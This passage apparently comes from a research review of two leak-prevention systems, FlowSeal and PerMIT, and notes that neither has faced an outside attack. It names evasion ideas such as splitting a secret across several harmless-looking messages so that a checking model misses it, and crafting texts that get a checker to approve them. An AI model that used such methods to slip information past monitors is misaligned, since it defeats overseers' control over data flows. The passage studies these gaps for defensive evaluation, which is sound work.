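No outside team appears to have published an attack on FlowSeal or PerMIT, and both systems' developers name attacks they haven't tried. Shim and colleagues suggest that an attacker could split one secret across several messages, each of which looks harmless to the checking model. Jiang and colleagues simulated attackers who adapt to PerMIT's rules for sharing notes, but the simulated reviewers accepted or rejected entries at preset rates. Nobody has yet searched for texts that would get a real checking model to approve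 them.
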